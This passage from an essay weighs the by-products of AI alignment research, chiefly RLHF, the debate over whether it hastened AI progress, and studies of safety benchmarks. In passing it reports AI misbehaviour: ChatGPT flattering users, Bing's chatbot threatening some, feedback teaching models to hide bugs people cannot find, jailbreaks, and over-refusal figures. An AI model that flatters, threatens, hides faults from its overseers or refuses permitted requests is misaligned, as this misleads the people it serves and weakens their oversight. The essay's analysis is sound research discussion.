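Exaggeration can also be harder to detect, as when someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. Hossenfelder accuses particle physicists of this tactic, which is known as "motte and bailey". Spinoff arguments make it easy. An advocate can suggest that space research repays its cost several times over and, when asked for the figures, point out that memory foam came from NASA. A reader objected to Hossenfelder that different physicists making different claims is not the same as one physicist switching between them. The same caution applies to spinoff arguments. NASA's Jim Bridenstine and Daniel Lockney made very different claims for spinoffs, but each may have meant exactly what he said.

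Motives still matter, because they affect how carefully people check their claims. Weinberg would have wanted the SSC even if it had produced no useful by-products, and Griffin would presumably say the same of a Moon base. There is nothing shameful in that, but someone who would support a project regardless of its by-products has little reason to find out what they are worth, so the public should ask somebody else for the estimate.

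## Learning from human feedback: an alignment method that made AI products better

The best-known by-product of alignment research is probably ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method researchers developed partly because they worried AI systems would pursue the wrong goals. Disputes about the Web or the camera chip are mostly about how much credit the laboratory deserves, but people also argue about whether ChatGPT did good or harm.

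### How the method works

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learnt from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. If someone types in a question, such a model may continue with more questions instead of answering.

To change this, developers first pay people to write good answers to a range of requests, and train the model to imitate those answers. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples.

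People then compare answers. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them from best to worst. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these rankings:

chance that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted chance is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point more than B, and 88% if A scores two points more. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

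Finally, the first model answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read each answer, so the model can get far more practice than human judges could supervise. But the reward model is an imperfect guide to what people like, and hard training can produce answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

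adjusted score = r(A) − β × log(p_new(A) / p_old(A))

Here p_new is the probability that the model now gives answer A, p_old is the probability before this stage of training, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model moves further from its earlier behaviour.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF* gives an example of training that went too far. OpenAI rewarded a model for positive text, and the model ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The reward in this example didn't come from people's comparisons, but a reward model trained on them can fail in the same way.

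### Why alignment researchers developed it

Reinforcement learning normally needs a programmer to define success. This is easy for chess but hard for a robot that has to scramble an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). If a simple definition captures the goal only roughly, the robot may satisfy it without doing what anybody wanted. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this problem to wider concerns about misaligned AI.

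They tested their solution on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough for most tasks. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learnt to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a suitable reward by hand.

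The basic idea was older. Christiano and colleagues cite many earlier experiments with human ratings and say they followed the same approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make it practical for large neural networks and much harder tasks. Jan Leike said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that probably "a lot of different people in the world invented it", and that he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had each reached the idea independently. That suggests other people were not far from finding the method. But all three cared about AI safety, so this is weaker evidence that a purely commercial team would have developed it just as soon.

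### A small model that people preferred

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which was efficient because ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT.

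Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

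Raters judged whether an answer did what the request asked, which GPT-3 often failed to do, so their preference for the small model doesn't mean it knew more than the large one. But customers could now get useful work from a model without being skilled at writing prompts, which is a capability gain in the broad sense.

Training with human feedback had a mixed effect on the alignment tax, the performance or money lost by making a system aligned. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests of reading and translation, but mixing in some of the original training text recovered much of the loss. For most customers, however, the tax was negative, because the aligned model was the better product. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

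### ChatGPT and later methods

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT and added conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. John Schulman, who led its creation, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the chat format made training easier because people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave, whereas completing a text helpfully was confusing for both the model and the people labelling its answers. Some of ChatGPT's quality therefore came from the decision to build a chatbot.

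Developers have since found simpler ways to use human preferences. *InstructionCP (2024)* describes three that don't necessarily require a separate reward model. One, Direct Preference Optimization, adjusts the language model directly to make the answers people preferred more likely relative to those they rejected. Another, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable.

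A bigger change came with reasoning models, which are trained on problems such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. OpenAI previewed its first in September 2024. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew says that the technique spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview (2025)* reports that companies were by then spending more computing on reinforcement learning than on initial training, though Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave his source as "what people say on Twitter". Much of that reinforcement learning doesn't use human preferences, so RLHF can't be credited with everything that reinforcement learning has added to AI.

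### How well it aligned the models

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where answers should have used only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction, it had no advantage, and when prompted to produce toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. It showed no improvement on tests of bias.

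Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they followed harmful instructions. The researchers had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so the models were largely behaving as trained. They also acknowledged that the models reflected the preferences of the researchers who gave the instructions and of a small group of contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

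Some faults came from the feedback. OpenAI said that ChatGPT was too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It also warned that ChatGPT could give plausible but false answers, and that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to correct them. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

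A more serious problem is that people can't reward behaviour they can't see. Leike gave the example of a model that writes complicated code. Its developers want it to learn not to write bugs, but their feedback could equally teach it "Don't write bugs that humans find." He also pointed to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. A model that refuses to help with a crime but agrees when the user presents it as a scene in a play hasn't learnt the rule its developers intended.

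RLHF clearly made models more helpful and somewhat more honest, but this is limited evidence that it would control a system whose work people cannot check.

### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on the method. He had never expected it to solve the whole alignment problem. He wanted to study harder techniques, such as having AI systems help people judge other systems, and these also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even the basic method was impractical.

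He argued that researchers can hardly work on the failures of RLHF until somebody has built it. With a working version, they can test which predicted dangers are real and learn how to turn a theory into a running system. If the field avoided everything useful to AI companies, its researchers would have little of this experience when they needed it.

Christiano also thought the downside was small. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But he called them wild guesses, and they cover only his own work, not RLHF as a whole.

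His other arguments are more debatable. He said that keeping AI unhelpful in order to slow it down is like opposing a better tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters resist them. That is a fair reply to someone who wants AI products to be bad, but not to someone who only wants alignment researchers to work on something else. He also expected that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly. ChatGPT's reception gives this some support, because OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, but it didn't astonish the public until December.

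In the comments below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano conceded that starting early had helped less than he hoped. Most of the follow-up techniques did not work well on models as weak as GPT-3. Researchers could have waited for stronger models, and by then others might have built RLHF anyway.

### Days, weeks or months

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, gave the most detailed criticism. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He thought ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also feared that it would draw in more companies, including large ones less careful than the existing laboratories, and make AI harder to regulate.

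Christiano replied that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was much more capable than GPT-3 even before it was trained on human feedback. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

The two were closer on the money than they first appeared. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, including spending inside companies such as Google, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that this was plausible. They still disagreed about how much time it represented:

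| Estimate | Whose | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models |
| 1–4 weeks | Christiano | The release of ChatGPT |
| 8–16 weeks | Habryka | The investment and competition that followed ChatGPT |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought money attracted by ChatGPT would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks of the speedup. All these figures are estimates, and "a few days" and "8–16 weeks" aren't directly comparable because the first is for one researcher's career and the second is for the launch of ChatGPT.

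### Would ordinary fine-tuning have been enough?

How much credit RLHF deserves depends on what developers would have done without it. They already knew how to fine-tune a model on example instructions. In 2021 two other teams published collections of such examples, called FLAN and T0. InstructGPT's answers beat those of GPT-3 models fine-tuned on these collections 78–79% of the time. But most of that gap is probably due to the collections' examples, which came from academic tests rather than customers' requests.

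A better comparison is with the model that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned only on their contractors' answers. Raters preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time. So RLHF made a noticeable difference, though ordinary fine-tuning had already produced a much more useful model than plain GPT-3.

Another comparison is between two of OpenAI's commercial models: text-davinci-002, which used supervised fine-tuning, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which used RLHF (VentureBeat, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*). Christiano considered the improvement real but modest. However, the older model had also benefited from human feedback, because it had learnt partly from answers that people had scored highly, and the newer one may have had other improvements.

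Critics can cite examples. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* contrasts ChatGPT with Galactica, which Meta released two weeks earlier and withdrew after complaints that it invented facts. The article attributes the difference to human feedback, but Galactica was also a different model, built for scientific text. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users after its release in February 2023. He believed, based on an outsider's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

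One participant suggested a sensible compromise, that RLHF only slightly improves a model's good answers but does more to prevent terrible ones. Large companies care a lot about terrible answers, so even a modest technical gain could have determined whether they were willing to release a product.

Schulman's view falls between the two sides. He said someone who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning by having people repeatedly correct the model's answers and training it on the corrections. A single round of human-written examples would not have been enough. In TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he goes further and suggests that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. But nobody had that hindsight, so his suggestion is weak evidence of when a rival would have succeeded.

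Google had already built chatbots, and Christiano expected the public to discover how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, although OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-4 too. Habryka replied that the only capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The quick spread of reasoning models doesn't settle this, because copying a successful method is much easier than developing it first.

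Without RLHF, useful chatbots might plausibly have arrived three months to a year later, though this is a guess. RLHF's share of their value is then 0.7–2.9% under the timing formula with a 3% discount rate. As with the Web, the share would be larger if the alternative had been permanently worse, but companies would have had a strong incentive to improve it.

### Blame and credit

The same percentages apply to any harm that chatbots do. If other people would have built RLHF a few months later, alignment researchers deserve little blame for the AI race and little credit for making chatbots helpful. Habryka complained that some defenders argued both that their work mattered because nobody else would do it and that it was harmless because somebody else would.

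Christiano's position can avoid this contradiction, because RLHF may have brought forward products and safety research by different amounts. Suppose it brought useful chatbots forward by three months, since ordinary fine-tuning was nearly as good, but brought research on human oversight forward by two years, since few other people were interested in it. RLHF would then have done more harm than good only if each month of earlier chatbots did over eight times as much harm as each month of earlier research did good.

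His concession about the follow-up techniques weakens this argument. If they had to wait for stronger models anyway, the useful head start may have been closer to six months than two years, which would lower the threshold from eight times to two. Critics who hold RLHF responsible for a long acceleration of AI face a similar difficulty, because they have to believe that companies with a strong commercial motive would have been slow to find it or a good substitute. If so, the researchers who found it also deserve more credit for whatever it taught people about alignment.

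## Whether capability gains count for or against alignment research

People who see no great danger in AI can treat a capability gain, such as the one from human feedback, as an ordinary spinoff. But those who fear that companies will build very powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it will consider the gain harmful, because it leaves less time to prepare.

A capability gain can also help safety indirectly, because companies are more willing to adopt a safety method that improves their products. So whether the gain counts for or against the research depends on how large these effects are.

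### The price of a day

A simple account of the research is:

net value = S + A − d × h

S is the safety benefit if only developers who care about safety adopt the method. A is the extra safety benefit when others adopt it for its performance. The research brings powerful AI forward by d days, and h is the expected harm from losing one day. S, A and d should include only what would not have happened without the research, as with other spinoffs.

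The numbers in this example are invented. Let one unit be a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe. A new training method removes 40 units of risk through careful developers and another 30 through careless ones. It also brings powerful AI forward by five days, at a cost of 10 units a day:

40 + 30 − 5 × 10 = +20

The method is worth having, but its capability gain counts against it. The gain adds 30 units of value through wider adoption but removes 50 through lost time, so the method is worth 20 units, while an equally safe method with no effect on performance would have been worth 40. If each lost day removes 20 units instead of 10, the method's net value is −30. It breaks even at 14 units a day. Two researchers who agree on what the method does can therefore disagree about whether to publish it if they value a day differently.

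The harm per day, h, is a net figure, because waiting gives people more time to make AI safe but postpones its benefits. One participant in these debates would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future, by about 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, having AI a day sooner is worth about 2.7 units. If a year's delay would lower the risk by a full percentage point, or 27 units a day, h is about 25. If it would lower the risk by less than 0.1 points, h is negative, and even someone who worries about catastrophe should welcome the acceleration.

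Another calculation places a high value on delaying AI by a day, even if the delay doesn't make AI any safer. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, postponing it by a day gives about ten billion people a 10% chance of one more day of life, or a billion days in total. Effective charities can save lives for roughly $0.50 per day of life, so the delay is worth about $500 million. But this counts only the benefit of delay and leaves out people who would die while waiting for cures that AI might have found.

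The formula also values every day equally, which may be wrong. Safety researchers may get more done in the last years before powerful AI, when they have more realistic systems to study. Faster progress now may also use up easy improvements that would otherwise come in quick succession later. If research takes away a year now but adds back half a year later, and later years are twice as valuable, the loss and gain cancel out. This assumption is optimistic because the half-year may never be regained, while the year is certainly lost.

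### Soares and the work that takes years in sequence

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, thinks trading time for other safety work is usually not worth it. Many people can share some kinds of work, but other work has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the last.

He illustrates this with a made-up case in which making AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too short to finish the four projects, even if the same research completes all the other 900 person-years.

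Soares compares the slow work to Einstein's development of general relativity, and suggests that a field may need a new generation of researchers before it can replace its bad concepts. He therefore rejects the defence that a project produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capability progress. He thinks those two units are usually work that many people could have done later.

In his example, losing two years does harm only if AI was due between 25 and 27 years from now. If it was due later, there was still enough time, and if it was due earlier, the work could not have been finished anyway. Nobody knows the date, but if AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 50 years from now, the chance that it was due in that two-year window is 5%. If unfinished work means catastrophe, this comes to about 68 units for each of the 730 days lost, almost five times the break-even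 point in the invented example above.

The same arithmetic weakens Soares's argument for people who expect powerful AI within ten years. If they are right, a 25-year project would fail with or without the acceleration, unless governments stopped AI development for a long time. Lost days matter only if the slowest essential work takes about as long as the time available. Soares says his real view is more complicated than the example, but he argues that long sequences of work are needed mainly by using analogies from the history of science.

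He makes an exception for theoretical research on the foundations of agency, for which his own institute is well known. He would like to see more of it even though it might speed up AI, partly because this kind of work is slow. One reader objected to his general argument, saying that such comparisons are vague enough for people to conclude whatever they like about their own research. This worry is reasonable, and it also applies to his exception for agency research.

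### Safety researchers' share of progress

Christiano estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety, and none of them worried about speeding up AI, they would accelerate overall progress by less than 1%. He thinks the effect would be small because safety researchers are not trying to make AI more capable, and because adding people to a crowded field brings diminishing returns.

One per cent of a year is less than four days, but an acceleration that small could still matter. If each day does 10 units of harm, as the example assumes, the total is almost 40 units, about as much as the direct safety benefit. The harm from acceleration has to be small compared with the good that safety researchers do, however small the acceleration is compared with the whole AI industry.

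Investment may speed up AI more than technical ideas do. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in total AI investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. If so, a by-product that impresses investors could easily speed up powerful AI more than one that slightly improves a model.

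Critics also point out that people concerned about safety helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, which have produced a large share of recent AI progress. Christiano agrees that these people probably sped up AI, especially by training GPT-3, but says they did so deliberately. If so, GPT-3 was not a spinoff of alignment research. This still matters to a funder who pays to train safety researchers, since some of them may go on to build the most capable models.

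### The case for a negative alignment tax

Some alignment researchers want their colleagues to look for methods that improve both safety and performance, which would make the alignment tax negative. They argue that companies have overwhelming commercial reasons to build more capable AI and will not reliably give up performance for safety. If a safe method also makes the best product, even a careless company has to adopt it to stay competitive.

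These researchers would probably prefer such a method to an equally safe one that leaves performance unchanged. They are assuming that A is larger than d × h, which is plausible for a method that prevents a catastrophe at companies that would otherwise have done nothing, but much less plausible for one that mainly makes a chatbot more pleasant.

A method can also make AI more capable overall (a negative tax) even if the part that makes it safer reduces capability. People who give feedback usually reward answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Rewarding helpfulness probably accounts for most of the commercial gain, and a developer could keep doing that but stop rewarding harmlessness. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that, across 53 models, those that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at avoiding unnecessary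 refusals, which gives some reason to think that caution makes models less helpful.

A negative alignment tax on today's methods doesn't mean that the safest AI will be the easiest to build. Companies could adopt every profitable safety method and leave out an expensive one that turns out to be essential. Alignment researchers also deserve less credit for a method that is widely adopted because it is profitable, since a company would probably have invented it before long.

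In 2022 Anthropic found that training with human feedback made its smaller models considerably worse on standard tests, while its two largest did as well as before or better. This suggests that as models grow, alignment training may reduce their capabilities less, or even improve them.

Supporters of a negative alignment tax also cite o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was better at problems with many steps and scored about four times as high on a hard test of resisting jailbreaks. They credit these gains to rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. But OpenAI did not state in its documentation whether it had trained o1 that way. The example also supports the claim that a capability method can improve safety better than it supports the claim that safety research improves capability.

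### Interpretability and debate

Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. Many people expect it to produce capability gains, because engineers who understand why a model works should find it easier to build a better one.

One example involves induction heads, a mechanism that Anthropic researchers studied in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will come next. In December 2022, a team led from Stanford used this behaviour to test alternatives to attention, the part of most language models that compares each word with the words before it. Attention requires a lot of computation in long texts. The alternatives required less but were bad at recalling earlier words, so the team built one specifically to recall them.

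The new design came close to attention at predicting ordinary text, and a small model that combined the two did better than attention alone. One of the team's two main diagnostic tasks came from interpretability research, and the other from older work on memory in neural networks. The team might therefore have found the same weakness without interpretability, though perhaps not as quickly.

This capability gain is real but modest. Christiano doubts that clever ideas from safety researchers have made much difference to AI progress, because most of it has come from spending more money on larger models. His view would be less convincing if developers began using interpretability to identify which expensive training runs to avoid.

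People also cite debate, which is a weaker example than it sounds. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a judge who cannot check the whole question. They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. A program that was given only six pixels of each picture identified 59% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 89% when two debaters chose them. The experiment tested a way to help a judge with limited information. It did not advance image recognition, because a normal program given the whole picture does better than either.

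### Safety tests that measure capability

Using the formula requires first distinguishing safety gains from capability gains. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests) can distinguish the two.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that best captures the differences between models. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A rank correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

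| Safety test | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safety training | −31.4% |
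| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 67.5%. About half of the safety tests were closely related to capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when people present such improvements as progress on safety.

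The way researchers calculate a score can decide the result. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always claims 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their scores differ:

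0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can look better calibrated only because it knows more. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues suggest several reasons for safetywashing. People tend to accept work by well-known safety researchers as safety work, companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants describe capability research in terms that funders like. None of this requires an intent to deceive, but a customer who mistakes a reasoning score for a safety score is just as misinformed if the company made the same mistake.

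A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of its work, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have more safety training. The correlation might then reflect the safety training, and a different set of models could change it. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not show causation and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that larger models will not solve.

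These correlations suggest that capability often raises safety scores, but they do not show that alignment research raises capability. In the formula, they mainly affect S. If next year's larger model would have fixed a problem anyway, researchers who fix it today deserve credit for one year's benefit. For this reason, Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to work on problems that will persist. But they also hope that someone will find training methods that make more safety properties improve with capability, so a high correlation can be a sign of success.

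### Newer measurements

Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that some kinds of safety test, including those for ethics and bias, were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. In one example from BBQ, a bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their reasoning scores than to their scores on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies report when they release a model.

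Tests of how a model tends to behave seem less closely tied to capability than tests of its knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' inclination to use dangerous abilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10%) between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more knowledgeable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

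Wang and colleagues also give good reasons to be careful with all such figures. In one of their tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Scores that averaged performance on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 for the share of safe records that models recognised as safe, down from 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. A program that called every record unsafe would get an official benchmark score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

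*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages. Higher scores on a general test went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47, but the correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. So a model was no harder to attack in the languages it handled unusually well. This result is compatible with that of Ren and colleagues, who studied differences between models, because subtracting the averages removes those differences.

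### Capability research defended by its safety by-products

AI companies also use the spinoff argument in reverse, defending the building of more capable models by pointing to the safety research these models make possible. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on "frontier" systems, meaning the most advanced ones. The same year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models."

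In 2026, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* tested this claim on papers and posts about AI safety, most of them from 2023 to 2025. A language model judged how far the main result of each depended on frontier AI:

| Dependence on frontier models | Number of works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, or weaker models were enough | 307 | 64.4% |
| Stronger models helped but were not essential | 157 | 32.9% |
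| Frontier models were essential | 13 | 2.7% |

One of the 13 was OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, in which a reasoning model considers written safety rules before it answers. Of the most cited quarter of the works, 7.3% needed frontier models. The share was 8.9% in research on controlling and monitoring AI, where a weak model may be unable to attempt the evasions that researchers want to prevent. About 87% of the interpretability works needed no model near the frontier.

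These figures are approximate. The author checked only ten of the ratings by hand and agreed with five, but none of the disagreements involved the top category. The collection also leaves out unpublished research inside AI companies, which is probably the most dependent on their newest models.

The results are strong evidence against the claim that most safety research needs the latest model, but they do not show that this research would have been possible without capability progress. One study in the "weaker models were enough" group used Llama 2, which was behind the frontier in 2024 but far ahead of any language model from 2019. Safety researchers evidently benefit from capability progress after a delay. This gives companies a reason to let outsiders study their existing models, which supports safety research more directly than building a stronger one.

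Anthropic's argument also supports keeping up with the frontier more than it supports advancing it. If competitors would build equally capable models at the same time, Anthropic can build and study such models without speeding up AI progress by many days. But then it can't take much credit for making the research possible, unless it studies the models more carefully than its competitors would.

Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. That ratio can rise even as the net effect on risk gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a company's work removes 40 units of risk and brings powerful AI forward by five days. It then triples the safety benefit to 120 units and doubles the acceleration to ten days, so the ratio rises by half. If each day of acceleration adds 10 units of risk, the net benefit rises from −10 to +20, but if each day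 adds 20 units, it falls from −60 to −80.
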